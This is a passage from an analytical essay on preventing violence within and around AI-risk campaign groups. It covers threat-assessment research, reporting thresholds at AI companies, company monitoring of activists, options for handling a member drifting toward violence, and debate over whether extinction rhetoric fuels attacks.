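J. Reid Meloy, the psychologist who developed the list, took part in both of those studies. He also co-wrote *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack* (Amman, Kupper and Meloy, 2026), a case study of the man who murdered 11 people at a Pittsburgh synagogue in 2018. It found that the killer showed 13 of the list's 18 indicators (72%). Four of these were warning behaviours that Meloy and his colleagues regard as signs of high or imminent risk: pathway, identification, last resort and energy burst. But this is a single case, and researchers who already know about an attack will naturally read an ambiguous remark as a sign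 of it. An independent team would need to score a large group of people in advance and then wait to see who carried out an attack. Attacks are so rare that this might take a very long time.

The list can still help someone decide what to ask. Its designers meant assessors to weigh the items using their own judgement, not add up a score. The most useful question it suggests for a worried friend is probably whether the person still sees any way forward other than violence.

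### Why people who notice say nothing

In an FBI study of 63 American active shooters, published in 2018, somebody had spoken to the shooter about worrying behaviour in 83% of cases. In 54%, at least one person who noticed had done nothing, and in only 41% had anybody told the police. (The figures add up to more than 100% because several people often noticed, and did different things.)

In research in Maryland published in 2016, Michael Williams, John Horgan and William Evans concluded that friends may be better placed than relatives, clergy or school counsellors to see the first signs of drift towards violence. Fear of the consequences was the main thing that stopped people from approaching a service that could help, even when no crime had taken place. It could also stop them from raising the matter with another friend. This is discouraging for a community that relies on its members to look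 after one another, because the members who know most about a friend's drift may also have the most to lose by speaking up.

Paul Thomas, Michele Grossman and colleagues asked people in Britain what they would do if someone close to them were becoming involved in violent extremism (*Community Reporting Thresholds*, 2017). Most said they would first try to talk the person out of it, then consult family or somebody they trusted, and go to the police only if that failed. They saw reporting as a way of caring for the person, but they dreaded a heavy-handed police response and worried about ruining a relationship over something they might have misunderstood. These were mostly answers about a hypothetical situation, and people may be braver in an interview than with a real brother or flatmate.

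Each of these worries is probably stronger in the AI safety community. A rationalist who prides herself on not jumping to conclusions may wait for evidence that never comes. Someone in a small protest group may share a house with the person they are worried about, as several members of Stop AI had done with Kirchner. People may fear that a police report will reach the newspapers and damage the cause. One person's despair is also harder to notice in a movement where people often talk about the end of the world.

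The British interviewees said they would find it easier to report to someone local, face to face, than to ring a national counter-terrorism hotline. They also wanted support for themselves and to know what would happen to the person they reported. A group can provide some of this with little effort by naming one approachable person to hear concerns, saying in advance that telling that person doesn't automatically mean telling the police, and explaining when the police would be told. PauseAI's safeguarding contact could do the job if members knew that worries about strangers' safety counted too. People who report also need to hear what came of it, because a volunteer who never finds out is unlikely to raise another concern.

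### Why screening everyone fails

Some groups may be tempted to avoid relying on friends by checking everybody. Suppose that a community has 10,000 participants, two of whom would turn violent. An organisation buys a screening tool that catches 90% of dangerous people and wrongly flags only 1% of the rest. Out of the two dangerous people it will flag 1.8 on average, and out of the 9,998 harmless ones it will flag about 100. The chance that a flagged person is dangerous is therefore

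*P*(dangerous | flagged) = (0.9 × 2) / (0.9 × 2 + 0.01 × 9,998) = 1.8 / 101.8 ≈ 1.8%.

So the tool flags about 102 people, of whom about one in 57 is a true case. If the organisation expelled them all, it would lose about 100 innocent people and still have a 19% chance of having missed at least one of the two true cases. For half of the flags to be right, the tool could flag no more than about one in 5,550 harmless people. Extremism researchers have no tool close to that accurate, or even one that catches 90% of true cases while flagging 1% of harmless people.

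The trouble is that violence is rare, not that the tool is flawed, so replacing a questionnaire with software would help only if the software made far fewer mistakes.

Acting on specific behaviour works better than screening everyone because most people never come under suspicion. Suppose that members speak up only when a person says he wants to hurt somebody. If Gill and colleagues' 64% applied here, an average of 1.3 of the two dangerous people would say so to a friend. Suppose that another 20 people say something similar in a bad moment and never act on it. Then about one in 17 of the people who cause concern is dangerous. That is ample reason to talk to someone, though not nearly enough to treat them as a criminal.

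The conversation may turn up a second sign, such as an interest in where an executive lives. If that sign appears in 80% of the dangerous people and 2% of the harmless ones, then roughly seven in ten of those who show both signs are dangerous. The 20, the 80% and the 2% are invented, and the calculation assumes that harmless people who show the first sign are no more likely than other harmless people to show the second. In reality, a harmless person who is angry and miserable may well show both. But threat assessment is supposed to work roughly this way, with each new fact reducing the number of people who might be dangerous before anybody takes a drastic step.

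Even with great skill, it will also miss people who tell nobody. By the same figures, that would be an average of 0.7 of the two dangerous people. Some of them will be like Owen, who only reads, and whose friends, if he has any, have never heard of the group.

### What watching costs

A false report of terrorism does much more harm to the person accused than a false report of a minor crime. In 2025 Anthropic reported a man to San Francisco police, saying he had told its chatbot, Claude, that he had bought a rifle and had the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "in his sights". Police neither arrested nor charged him, and he later told *The San Francisco Standard* that he had been joking, according to Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* (2026). Anthropic did not give police the messages, so they couldn't judge how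 serious the threat was. Reporting him was reasonable because the alleged remark named a target and a weapon, but withholding the messages left him under suspicion on grounds that nobody outside the company could check.

OpenAI made the opposite decision in another case. Mother Jones (2026) reports that OpenAI staff debated whether to tell police about a ChatGPT user, and the company's leaders decided that the case didn't meet their threshold of "credible and imminent" risk. The company banned the account. Eight months later, in February 2026, the 18-year-old user killed eight people, including five children, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Local police already knew of other worrying behaviour, so a report from OpenAI might not have changed anything, but it would have given them more information. We can't tell from these two cases where the threshold should be. To judge that, we would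 need the companies to publish how many people they flagged and how many of those went on to commit violence.

The law professor Eric Goldman told the *Standard* that companies could face serious liability if they stay silent and a crime follows. He thinks that as the public comes to hate these companies more, they will feel more pressure to report people whom the police shouldn't be targeting. Campaign groups have a similar incentive to report too readily, because a false report mostly harms one unhappy member, while missing an attacker could destroy the group.

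People in distress may respond to all this by saying less. In September 2026, deputies in Lee County, Florida, arrested a woman who had allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" the sheriff's office and later that she had a new gun. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's systems flagged the messages, human reviewers read them, and the company passed them on. The sheriff says the woman described using AI as a "diary". She faces a felony charge, and a court has yet to decide what she meant. Anthropic could hardly have ignored a threat followed by a claim to have a new gun. But other people who confide dark thoughts to a chatbot or a moderator will have read the sheriff's warning that nobody is truly anonymous. If they stop confiding, leakage becomes rarer, and it is the sign that friends have the best chance of catching.

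People with a mental illness are likely to come under suspicion first, but mental illness is a poor guide to who is dangerous. *From violent lone-actor types to lone-actor grievance-fueled violence* cites a comparison of 119 lone actors with 448 terrorists who belonged to groups, in which the odds of a history of mental illness were 13.5 times as high among the lone actors. The ratio is so large because very few of the terrorists in groups had such a history, and about two thirds of the lone actors had no known history of mental illness either. *Mental disorder, psychological problems and terrorist behaviour*, a meta-analysis from 2022, concluded that terrorists as a whole are no more likely to have such problems than the general public. Around one American adult in five has a mental illness in any given year. In the community of 10,000, that would be 2,000 people, and even if both of the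 dangerous members were among them, 999 out of every 1,000 would be harmless. An illness can matter in an individual case, as it may in the prosecution of Moreno-Gama, but it should prompt an offer of help rather than a report.

### When a company watches its critics

AI companies have good reason to look out for attackers. Five days after the firebombing of Altman's home, a man followed an employee into Anthropic's lobby and showed a guard an envelope with a senior executive's name on it. The Currency's *The AI backlash has tech executives fearing for their lives* reports that he said the executive was "going to be killed" and that he needed to warn someone. The encounter ended without violence. His words could have been a threat or a sincere attempt to prevent a murder, and a guard who knew nothing about him had no way to tell which.

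In September 2026 Daniel Boguslaw reported in *The American Prospect* that Anthropic was building "an extensive monitoring system" to track activists who oppose the rapid development of AI, and was taking a "pre-crime" approach. The report drew mainly on job adverts and an interview two of the company's security managers had given the year before. One of them, Keon Ellison, said that samdesk, a risk-detection company, had warned Anthropic's staff that the organisers of a protest had brought it forward. The warning gave staff an hour to send an executive to a hotel's service entrance. In the remarks Boguslaw quotes, Ellison does not say what the protest was about.

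Boguslaw also found an advert for an intelligence specialist who would track "activism" along with terrorism, crime and hostile states. Another advert, Anthropic's *Enterprise Threat Intelligence Lead, Global Safety, Intelligence & Security*, has almost the same list.

Anthropic did not answer Boguslaw's questions, but its statements elsewhere and its job adverts suggest that it means to judge people by their behaviour. In July it told *The Wall Street Journal* that it tracks "concerning behavior over time through a person-of-interest process" to catch escalation early. The *Journal* found that Anthropic's security staff had already been tracking several of the people involved in incidents that the company reported to police. The Enterprise Threat Intelligence advert separates this work from the wider job of following world events, and says that a different team assesses individuals and groups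 who may pose a risk. Anthropic's advert for a *Protective Intelligence Analyst*, a job of that kind, asks for established threat assessment methods.

"Pre-crime" comes from a Philip K. Dick story in which police arrest people for murders they haven't yet committed. The term does not appear in the managers' remarks that Boguslaw quotes. One manager spoke of "proactive and predictive and preventative" work, a grandiose description of what any threat assessment team tries to do. samdesk's *Inside a Modern GSOC*, a page advertising a session with Ellison, is about detecting events quickly from public sources. Knowing that a crowd will be outside a hotel at noon is different from knowing who is in it and what they believe.

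The published evidence therefore shows that Anthropic follows protests near its staff and keeps records on individuals who have worried it. It doesn't show that Anthropic keeps records on people who have only protested. But the company hasn't publicly ruled that out, so it is responsible if campaigners suspect it. Activism is lawful, and listing it beside terrorism encourages analysts to treat the two as differing only in degree. Anthropic could remove much of the doubt by saying what a person has to do before it opens a file on them, who reviews the decision and when it deletes the file.

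The question is more pressing because AI is making surveillance cheap. Watching every member of a movement used to require more staff than most organisations could afford. The day after Boguslaw's report, Anthropic disclosed that people linked to the governments of Mali, China and Iran had used Claude to streamline surveillance, according to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026). As the cost falls, a company or a government may watch a whole movement simply because it can, and will then have a list like the 102 names.

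Companies also need campaigners to be willing to talk to them. Stop AI's members would have found it harder to warn companies about Kirchner if they had believed that the person answering the call was keeping a file on the callers.

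## Should a group expel the person, keep talking or call the police?

Stop AI's members combined several responses after Sam Kirchner allegedly turned violent, and the order matters. Nobody appears to have tested such responses on AI campaigners. The closest guidance comes from threat assessors who advise schools and employers. One example is SIGMA's *Behavioral Threat Assessment & Management*, a guide for organisations in the San Francisco Bay Area. It draws mainly on research into school attacks and on its writers' experience, but a school has far more power over a pupil than PauseAI has over a volunteer.

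### Eight possible responses

| Response | Purpose | How it can go wrong | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private talk | Find out what the person meant and how they are | The friend promises secrecy, or the talk inflames a grievance | Someone the person trusts |
| Mental health support | Relieve despair and arrange treatment | Everyone assumes that a referral has solved the problem | Friends can offer help; only clinicians can treat |
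| Loss of role and access to money | Keep the group's funds, accounts and name out of the person's hands | The person feels humiliated and turns on whoever said no | Leaders, preferably two together |
| Expulsion | Protect members and show that the rule is real | Friends lose touch, or the person starts a harder group | Whoever has that power under the group's rules |
| Private warning to other groups | Stop the person starting afresh where nobody knows them | Rumours harden into a blacklist | One safeguarding contact to another |
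| Public warning | Reach people whom nobody thought to call | An innocent person's reputation never recovers | Leaders, after telling the police |
| Notice to possible targets | Let them protect themselves | It frightens people needlessly | Anyone who knows of the danger |
| Report to police | Bring in people who can investigate and search | Officers do nothing, or do too much | Anyone |

According to SIGMA, most people who come to a threat assessment team's attention are in crisis and want help. They usually respond well to someone who listens, doesn't overreact to venting and helps with the underlying problem, though direct contact sometimes makes things worse. The best person to talk to them is someone they already trust, whatever that person's job. But close friends may be unable to believe the person could be violent, so they need someone else to check their judgement.

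Referring the person to a doctor is not enough on its own, because someone still has to find out whether they went and whether it helped. Confidentiality may stop a therapist from telling friends anything, but friends can still tell the therapist what they have heard, which the therapist may not know.

School guides barely cover money, but the alleged assault on Stop AI's leader suggests that no single member should have to refuse someone money in person. A group can freeze the account instead, and a temporary freeze is easier to accept and to reverse.

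A warning to another group is useful only if it is specific enough to act on, such as "He asked us twice where an executive lives". A vague warning such as "keep an eye on him" just starts a rumour. Publicity helped a Maryland trooper stop three of the Zizians, but it is the hardest response to undo, and it may convince a desperate person that they have nothing left to lose. It makes most sense when the person has disappeared or there are too many possible targets to call. SIGMA suggests giving each target a single contact and an accurate account of the danger, since frightened people can feel too helpless to protect themselves.

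A call to the police may not achieve much. CNA (2025), an American research organisation, notes that most threat assessment cases begin before the person has done anything that would support a criminal charge. That may be why Stop AI's first call had no result. Officers can still check on someone's welfare, and in California they can ask a court for an order to keep guns away from a dangerous person.

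### How militants restrain one another

Members also restrain each other informally, even in violent groups, which rarely do as much harm as they could. *The internal brakes on violent escalation* (Busher, Holbrook and Macklin, 2018) examines this restraint in three movements: British and international jihadis from the early 2000s to 2016, the British extreme right in the 1990s, and British animal liberation activists from the mid-1970s to the early 2000s. The researchers searched memoirs, movement magazines, court transcripts and other records for moments when members argued against escalation, tried to stop it or punished it afterwards. They sorted these into five kinds of brake, with 20 subtypes.

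| Kind of brake | What members do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Doubt that they could win a violent struggle; warn of losing public support; court allies who dislike violence; spot political openings; point to milder tactics that work | British National Party (BNP) activists decided that they couldn't beat anti-fascists in street fights |
| Moral | Appeal to general principles, such as mercy; declare some people off limits | Al-Qaeda's leader listed groups of people whom fighters must not normally attack |
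| Self-image | Tell stories of the group's restraint; disown more violent groups; reward restraint and punish excess; expect little violence | An animal liberation support group refused its usual funding to activists on trial after an arson attack on a pub |
| View of opponents | Avoid lumping opponents together; see the public as possible converts; let members keep outside friends; decline to treat the police as the enemy | Far-right activists who distinguished left-wing militants from newspaper sellers felt guilty after attacking the sellers |
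| Organisational | Train for restraint and not for violence; pursue modest goals; keep places where moderates and radicals can argue; fear losing control of the movement; waste energy on feuds with rivals | Moderates used *Arkangel*, a magazine founded by radical animal liberationists, to criticise violent tactics |

Busher and colleagues don't claim that any of these brakes works, or say which works best. For example, no similar attack followed the one on the pub, but there might have been none even without the brakes. They also warn against using the typology as a checklist. A group whose members constantly argue against violence may be safely peaceful, or it may be about to split over the issue.

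A written norm against violence mainly helps members see themselves as a group that doesn't use it. They can say "we don't do that" without arguing the point again each time, and newcomers who have signed the norm are less likely to arrive expecting a fight. It can also specify whom members must never harm and set a penalty in advance.

The other brakes mostly depend on people rather than a code of conduct. Someone has to notice that a new bill has given lobbying a better chance, or remind an angry volunteer that many employees of AI companies are frightened too. Busher, Holbrook and Macklin (2021) argue in *How the “Internal Brakes” on Violent Escalation Work and Fail* that people are more likely to hold back if they expect other members to disapprove, especially members with high status. That is a problem when the person drifting towards violence has the highest status in the group, as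 a co-founder may.

Respected members also have to defend the rule against clever exceptions. Al-Muhajiroun, a British jihadi group, had long avoided direct association with terrorism, but its activists argued that they had religious authority for violence once Islamic State declared a caliphate. A rule that allowed violence "as a last resort" would be just as weak in a community where many people think time is running out.

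The typology supports both sides of the dispute over whether to delete talk of violence. A ban like Stop AI's strengthens the group's self-image, while open threads like LessWrong's can do what *Arkangel* did.

Much of the restraint that Busher and colleagues found came just after an attack. When activists used explosive devices in Bristol in 1989 and 1990, readers of animal liberation magazines wrote in to express shock and disgust. Nobody in the movement used that type of device again, although some continued to use incendiary ones. If the letters helped, the AI safety community's condemnations after the attack on Altman's home may have influenced its own members as well as reporters.

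People sometimes abandon an attack without any group stepping in. In 1984 Kerry Noble, a leader of an American extremist group, was about to bomb a gay church in Kansas City, but he looked around, saw that the people there were no different from himself and gave up the plan. A movement makes that kind of recognition more likely when it keeps describing its opponents as human beings, as Stop AI did at its vigil.

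### What expulsion does

Expulsion protects the remaining members and lets the group say truthfully that the person no longer belongs to it. But the people expelled can form a more hardline group, as Stop AI's founders did after PauseAI US removed them. Other splits have ended far worse. The British National Party set up Combat 18 to defend itself against anti-fascists, then banned it when the party turned to elections. According to Busher and colleagues, the ban in effect made Combat 18 more violent, because the party's more moderate members lost influence over it. Combat 18 turned much of its violence on rivals inside the movement, which led to a murder, and then it fell apart.

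An expelled individual may have no faction to join, but may also have nobody left to talk to. SIGMA warns that suspending or expelling a person makes them harder to monitor, and imagines that person thinking, "I have lost everything. I have only a short time to act." The U.S. Secret Service's *Enhancing School Safety Using a Threat Assessment Model* (2018) says that former pupils carried out several school attacks, some after the school had removed them and others after they had grown too old for it. This doesn't show that expulsion causes attacks, because schools tend to expel pupils who already worry them, and the guide doesn't report how many expelled pupils never hurt anyone.

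People who leave extremist groups often become less violent, but that is weak evidence for expelling someone from a peaceful group. In 1989 a British far-right activist took part in an attack on a meeting in a London library. Most of the people there were women, and seventeen people went to hospital. He eventually left the movement because he was ashamed, and he began to help anti-fascists. The people he left had encouraged his violence, whereas someone expelled from PauseAI or Stop AI loses friends who oppose violence.

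Most research on online bans is about whole forums. Eshwar Chandrasekharan and colleagues reported in 2017 that after Reddit closed two hateful forums, many of their users left the site, and those who stayed used at least 80% less hate speech. In 2021 Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues studied two other Reddit communities that had moved to their own websites. Both became less active and attracted fewer newcomers, but one of them, a community of Donald Trump's supporters, showed more signs of toxicity and radicalisation. A ban may therefore shrink a group's audience while hardening the people who follow it elsewhere, though neither study measured violence.

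Banning someone doesn't protect the people they might hurt. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) treats a ban and a police report as separate decisions. According to OraCore's *Why OpenAI Must Stop Treating Violent Threats as a Threshold Test*, an opinion article that calls for earlier reports, Altman later wrote to the community in Tumbler Ridge that he was "deeply sorry" the company had banned the attacker's account without reporting it to the police.

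A group can end someone's membership without ending all contact. The U.S. Secret Service advises schools to stay connected to pupils they have suspended or expelled. In a campaign group, one person could agree to ring the former member every few days while somebody else supports anyone the former member has hurt. The victim should not have to make those calls. If the former member stops answering, the group has lost its best source of information and should reconsider whom to warn.

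A group also shouldn't automatically expel people for everything that sounds violent. The U.S. Secret Service's *What Is A Behavioral Threat Assessment In School* (2025) says that threat assessment is not a disciplinary process and doesn't involve zero tolerance. SIGMA adds that automatic, severe penalties discourage people from reporting what worries them. A group can reasonably expel anyone who commits an assault, but if a single dark joke means expulsion, Tom's friends probably won't report his jokes.

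### From a dark joke to a stated plan

Suppose Tom, the invented volunteer, writes in his chapter's chat that it would be no great loss if an AI executive's plane crashed. The joke is unpleasant but involves no plan. Marta, who runs the chapter, saves a copy, hides the message and calls him. She tells him the group doesn't make such jokes and asks whether he is all right. He says he was tired. She sends the safeguarding contact a two-line note, and nobody needs to do anything more.

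A month later Tom has stopped handing out leaflets. He tells a friend that petitions are useless and that he can see why someone would shoot an executive. SIGMA divides the path to an attack into ideation, planning, preparation and implementation, and Tom may be at the first stage. Many people have passing thoughts of violence and most never act on them, so the remark is a reason to find out more. Marta and the friend ask him directly whether he is thinking of hurting anyone, including himself. They ask what has changed in his life and offer to go with him to a doctor. Marta also takes him off any job with access to money or executives' contact details.

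If Tom convinces them that he was only venting, they can keep in touch with him and not call the police. If he says he is seriously considering violence, professional advice differs on when to call. The U.S. Secret Service tells schools to notify the police immediately about a student who is "thinking about or planning" violence. SIGMA recommends that a trained team, normally including a police officer, gather information first. Marta has no such team, so she should follow the Secret Service's stricter advice and call the police.

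Next, Tom says that he has found out where the executive lives and when she is at home. He has moved from ideation to planning, and both standards now require a report. SIGMA recommends close supervision for someone who poses a threat that isn't yet imminent, but a protest chapter can't supervise anybody. Marta calls the police and the company's security staff, and suspends Tom. The friend can stay in contact with him if the police agree that it is safe.

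OpenAI's test for telling the police about a user is whether there is an "imminent and credible" risk. If Marta took that test literally, she might wait too long, because Tom has mentioned neither a weapon nor a date. OpenAI says it applies the test flexibly when a user leaves out such details. Tom's friends also have less reason to wait than OpenAI does, because they know him and can recognise a change, while the company has to judge strangers from their conversations with a chatbot.

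If Tom then says he has a gun or names a day, whoever hears it should call 911 at once, without waiting for a committee's approval. Nobody should go to his flat to reason with him. If he suddenly goes silent, that is also a reason to update the police, because SIGMA warns that someone who drops out of sight may have given up the idea or may just have become more secretive.

The case continues even if the police talk to Tom and let him go. SIGMA expects a team to follow most cases for weeks or months and to plan for difficult dates, including court hearings. Stop AI last had contact with Kirchner on the evening before a court hearing.

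### Defamation, privacy and the police

People may keep quiet for fear of being sued for defamation, which is roughly a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation. Truth is a defence, and many legal systems also protect honest warnings to people with a good reason to hear them, such as the police or a possible victim. A public post usually gets less protection. It is safest to write down what somebody saw or heard, with the date, and to leave out diagnoses and predictions. "On 3 March he told me that he wanted to hurt her" is much easier to defend than "he's a psychopath". Repeating somebody else's accusation can be as risky as making it, so for anyone who learns of a remark second-hand, it is safer to speak to the person who heard it.

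Fear of breaking privacy law can also stop people from speaking up. SIGMA explains that the American law on school records doesn't prevent a teacher from passing on what a pupil said in conversation, and that health privacy rules have exceptions for patients who threaten themselves or others. Those laws don't normally apply to a campaign group. In Europe, data protection law may apply to a group that keeps files on people. SIGMA encourages teams to keep their records for as long as the law allows, because someone may remain dangerous after leaving. That seems excessive for a protest group, whose notes will mostly describe harmless people. Few people should be able to read the notes, and someone should regularly delete those that led to no further concern.

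Calling the police can put the person in danger. Many attackers have been suicidal, according to SIGMA, and some hoped that the officers who responded would kill them. A caller who presents a guess as fact can increase the danger, because officers who expect a gun, as San Francisco's may have done with Kirchner, will approach a depressed man very differently from officers who don't. Callers should distinguish what they know from what they suspect, mention any sign that the person is suicidal, and ask whether a mental health crisis team can attend. A group can find out in advance which local services offer this. If an attack may be about to happen, though, the caller shouldn't delay to arrange a gentler response.

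## Does talk of extinction push people towards violence?

Marta can help Tom only after he has begun to despair. Critics of the AI safety community ask whether its speakers and writers cause such despair by telling people that AI is about to kill everyone.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt makes the charge most directly. She told Goldman that "young, anxious followers, looking for purpose" can become radicalised by apocalyptic talk even if nobody calls for violence. She accepts that Elmore has never advocated violence but objects to her "raising the stakes about doom". In Techdirt, Weiss-Blatt suggests that waiting for an apocalypse is so stressful that people become less able to cope with anything else, and that a few start to entertain the idea of killing AI developers. In December 2024 she asked publicly whether Stop AI was creating the next Unabomber, a reference to Theodore Kaczynski, who killed three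 people in a long bombing campaign against modern technology. She deserves some credit for worrying about the group almost a year before Kirchner disappeared, though he is accused of punching a colleague and making threats, not of a bombing.

Émile Torres, who knew Kirchner, is more concerned with how people reason than with how anxious they are. Torres told The Atlantic, in remarks repeated in Futurism's *Anti-AI Activist on the Run as Police Warn That He's Armed*, that people can commit to nonviolence and still have an apocalyptic mindset that inclines them to think "maybe any measure might be justifiable". Yudkowsky and others have good reasons for denying that violence follows from a belief in extinction, but people can find a bad argument tempting.

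In *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, Abrams (2026) compares talk of AI doom with the propaganda of Islamic State, which used a vision of the end times to create urgency and excuse brutality. But Islamic State also ordered its followers to kill, so its record can't show what apocalyptic talk does by itself. Abrams also says that LaSota came to embrace violence as a way to stop AI, although none of the killings linked to the Zizians appears to have had that aim.

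### How campaigners answer

Campaigners often reply that AI really does endanger everyone, and that a warning can be true whatever a listener does with it. The second point is right, but a true warning can still have bad effects. Somebody who shouts "fire" in a burning theatre should think about the crush at the exits. One LessWrong commenter added that members of dangerous movements also regard their core beliefs as plain facts.

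Another reply is that people don't judge environmentalism by a few arsonists. The anti-abortion movement is a closer comparison, because many of its supporters believe that doctors are killing children on an enormous scale. Nearly all of them have stayed peaceful, but the few who bombed clinics used that belief to justify the attacks.

*The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports a Politico poll in which most Americans accepted that AI could destroy humanity. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters, of whom 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Most of them didn't seem to dwell on it, since 25% of all voters expected extinction but left AI out of their top two issues. The remaining 2% ranked AI among their top two issues. That is still more than three million people,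 and almost none of them have attacked anybody.

These figures refute any claim that the belief usually leads to violence, but Weiss-Blatt is talking about a vulnerable few. Suppose that three of those three million people would turn violent anyway, and that frightening rhetoric raises the number to six. The number of attackers would double, but the share who stay peaceful would fall only from 99.9999% to 99.9998%, a change no poll could detect.

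Campaigners also point out that the heads of AI companies say similar things. Elon Musk has called AI a "fundamental existential risk for human civilization", and Abrams blames industry leaders at least as much as activists. Fortune's *Anti-AI sentiment is rising and it's starting to turn violent* (2026) remarks that hardly any other consumer product comes with such consistent warnings from its makers that it might destroy civilisation. A frightened person may therefore have got the idea from an executive without ever hearing of PauseAI. This makes it harder to blame a particular campaigner, but if such talk is dangerous, campaigners and executives share the responsibility.

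### Critics, extremists and ignored grievances

Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, thinks people conflate very different groups. In *War Against Technology* (2026), he distinguishes people who want AI regulated from extremists who want to destroy technology by force. He adds that some movements want to dismantle the whole technological system but use only legal or nonviolent means, so even a radical aim doesn't make a group violent. He argues that treating peaceful critics as extremists could make things worse, because it would seem to confirm what the extremists say about surveillance and oppression. A Lowy Institute article applies the distinction to PauseAI and Stop AI, which it describes as expressions of "genuine public concern, not extremism".

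Most of the recent attacks that Lubrano describes had little to do with extinction by AI. In November 2025, anarchists set fire to the construction site of a data centre in Meudon, France, and accused its owner of complicity in mass surveillance and genocide. Early in 2026, another anarchist network cut the power to 45,000 homes in Berlin, describing this as a blow against the fossil fuel industry and power-hungry data centres. These attackers were angry about harm they thought technology was already doing. By contrast, the man accused of attacking Altman's home reportedly carried a document about the existential dangers of AI.

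Lubrano does, however, list "a pervasive sense of apocalyptic urgency" among the traits of anti-technology extremism. He also admits that nobody has a proper database of attacks by such extremists, so researchers can't yet count how many attackers expected a catastrophe.

His other main point is that ignored grievances contribute to extremism, and he uses the Luddites as an example. He says in AlterNet's *Americans are fighting rapid technological change* that the people affected will act when "authorities are too busy, or just don't care enough, to regulate".

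Some survey research fits this view. PsyPost's *Political anger fuels support for violence mainly when voters feel ignored* describes a study in which angrier people were more likely to support political violence and other antisocial behaviour, mainly if they thought public officials didn't care about their opinions. Hedrih's *Two kinds of political alienation pull support for violence in opposite directions* (2026) reports that people in four European countries were more likely to support political violence if they felt that society shut out their group. Neither finding is about AI, but both suggest that politicians could lower the risk by meeting campaigners and taking their worries seriously. Campaigners should be careful about making this argument themselves, because it sounds like a threat that somebody will get hurt if they are ignored.

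Other researchers put less weight on talk of extinction. Experts quoted in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism* (Combs, 2026) think the industry creates desperation when it presents AI as both disruptive and inevitable. *Beyond Misuse*, a theoretical article, argues that AI is creating the conditions for political violence by changing labour markets and institutions. If that is right, people could become violent over AI without believing it will kill anyone.

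### From fear to violence

The charge combines three claims: that talk of extinction distresses people, that this distress makes some of them more likely to use violence, and that softer wording would reduce the danger. Someone could accept the first and reject the other two.

Talk of extinction changes what people believe. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) gave 89 people the same survey before and after a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares's book with Yudkowsky. Afterwards, the median estimate of the risk was 70%. Among people who had known little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it, whereas 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. The audience had chosen to come, so other people might react less strongly. Still, estimates changed most among newcomers,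 who are the people Weiss-Blatt worries about.

The survey covered risk and priorities, not distress. The evidence that such beliefs make people miserable comes mostly from individuals, such as Kirchner, whose friends thought he was suffering under the strain, and some of the people Brennan describes. These cases show that it happens, but not how often. Some people may even find apocalyptic beliefs helpful. The psychologist Matthew Billet told DW that people can better tolerate threats that distress others if they believe that their actions matter and that a utopia will follow the apocalypse. AI campaigners don't expect a utopia after extinction, but many believe that their actions matter.

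The evidence for the second claim is weaker. Anastasio, Perliger and Shortland surveyed 1,202 people for *How Emotional Traits and Practices Lead to Support* (2023) and found that aspects of anger and anxiety were associated with greater support for political violence. GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026) quotes a study that found a "robust association" between fear of technology and support for political violence among American adults. But people who fear technology may be worried about losing a job or being watched rather than about extinction, and an association doesn't show that the fear came first.

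In the most relevant study of apocalyptic belief, *End of world beliefs are common*, Billet, White and colleagues (2026) asked 1,409 American adults whether the end of the world was near, who or what would cause it, whether they could influence it, and whether it would be good or bad. Each participant then read about one of five kinds of global risk (Petrova 2026, *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*). People who thought the end was close saw these risks as more severe and supported "extreme actions" against them more strongly.

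The actions themselves are less alarming than that sounds. IFLScience's *Nearly a third of Americans believe that the world will end* lists them as spending 10% of America's GDP on the problem, imposing martial law, and completely overthrowing the government and social order. Only the last clearly suggests violence, and none involves attacking a particular person. Because the study covered five kinds of risk, only about 280 participants would have answered about technology, which included unregulated AI. The study also found that nearly three in ten Americans expect the world to end in their lifetime, so the belief is far too common to identify dangerous people.

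All these studies also measure attitudes, and people who hold radical beliefs often don't act on them. *Vice Explanations for Conspiracism, Fundamentalism, and Extremism* describes the correlation between radical beliefs and radical action as "rather low". Fear plausibly makes a few people more likely to attack somebody, but researchers haven't shown this for fear of extinction by AI.

Nobody appears to have tested the third claim for AI. Researchers could randomly assign people to read a stark or a measured version of the same warning, then ask about their distress, their sense of hope and their support for violence. This wouldn't measure the effect on actual attacks, but campaigners would learn more than they know now.

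Research on other subjects suggests that the right intervention can change attitudes. *What Predicts Support for Political Violence?* reanalyses studies from 1995 to 2025 and finds that young adults are the most likely to support political violence in many recent surveys. They were also by far the most affected in two experiments, one in the United States that aimed to reduce support for violence and one in India that aimed to increase it. This makes Weiss-Blatt's concern about young followers more credible and suggests that it is worth trying to reassure young people. Dolan (2026), in *People who think the world lacks meaning*, reports that simple exercises in finding everyday meaning might reduce violent intentions, but deliberately doing an exercise is very different from hearing a slightly gentler slogan.

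Softer wording could also push people towards violence. If every moderate group stopped talking about extinction, people who were already frightened might conclude that only extremists took their fear seriously.

### Changes in the message

Campaigners have begun to change their message without waiting for such research. After Kirchner disappeared, Remmelt Ellen asked others to stop saying that AI might kill everyone by 2027. Stop AI's slogans had included "AI Will Kill Us All" and "Stop AI or We're All Gonna Die". The group has since adopted the more hopeful message that Matthew Hall wanted, though Hall thinks resistance to the gloomier message was part of what upset Kirchner.

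PauseAI's central demand is more hopeful, since a pause would be pointless if everyone were certain to die. Elmore has held up a sign saying "Humanity can't survive smarter-than-human AI", which is also a conditional warning, because people could decide not to build it. But a listener who assumes that companies will build it anyway will hear a prediction of certain death. Speakers can guard against this by spending as much time on how people could prevent the disaster as on the disaster itself.

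### Can an honest speaker soften the warning?

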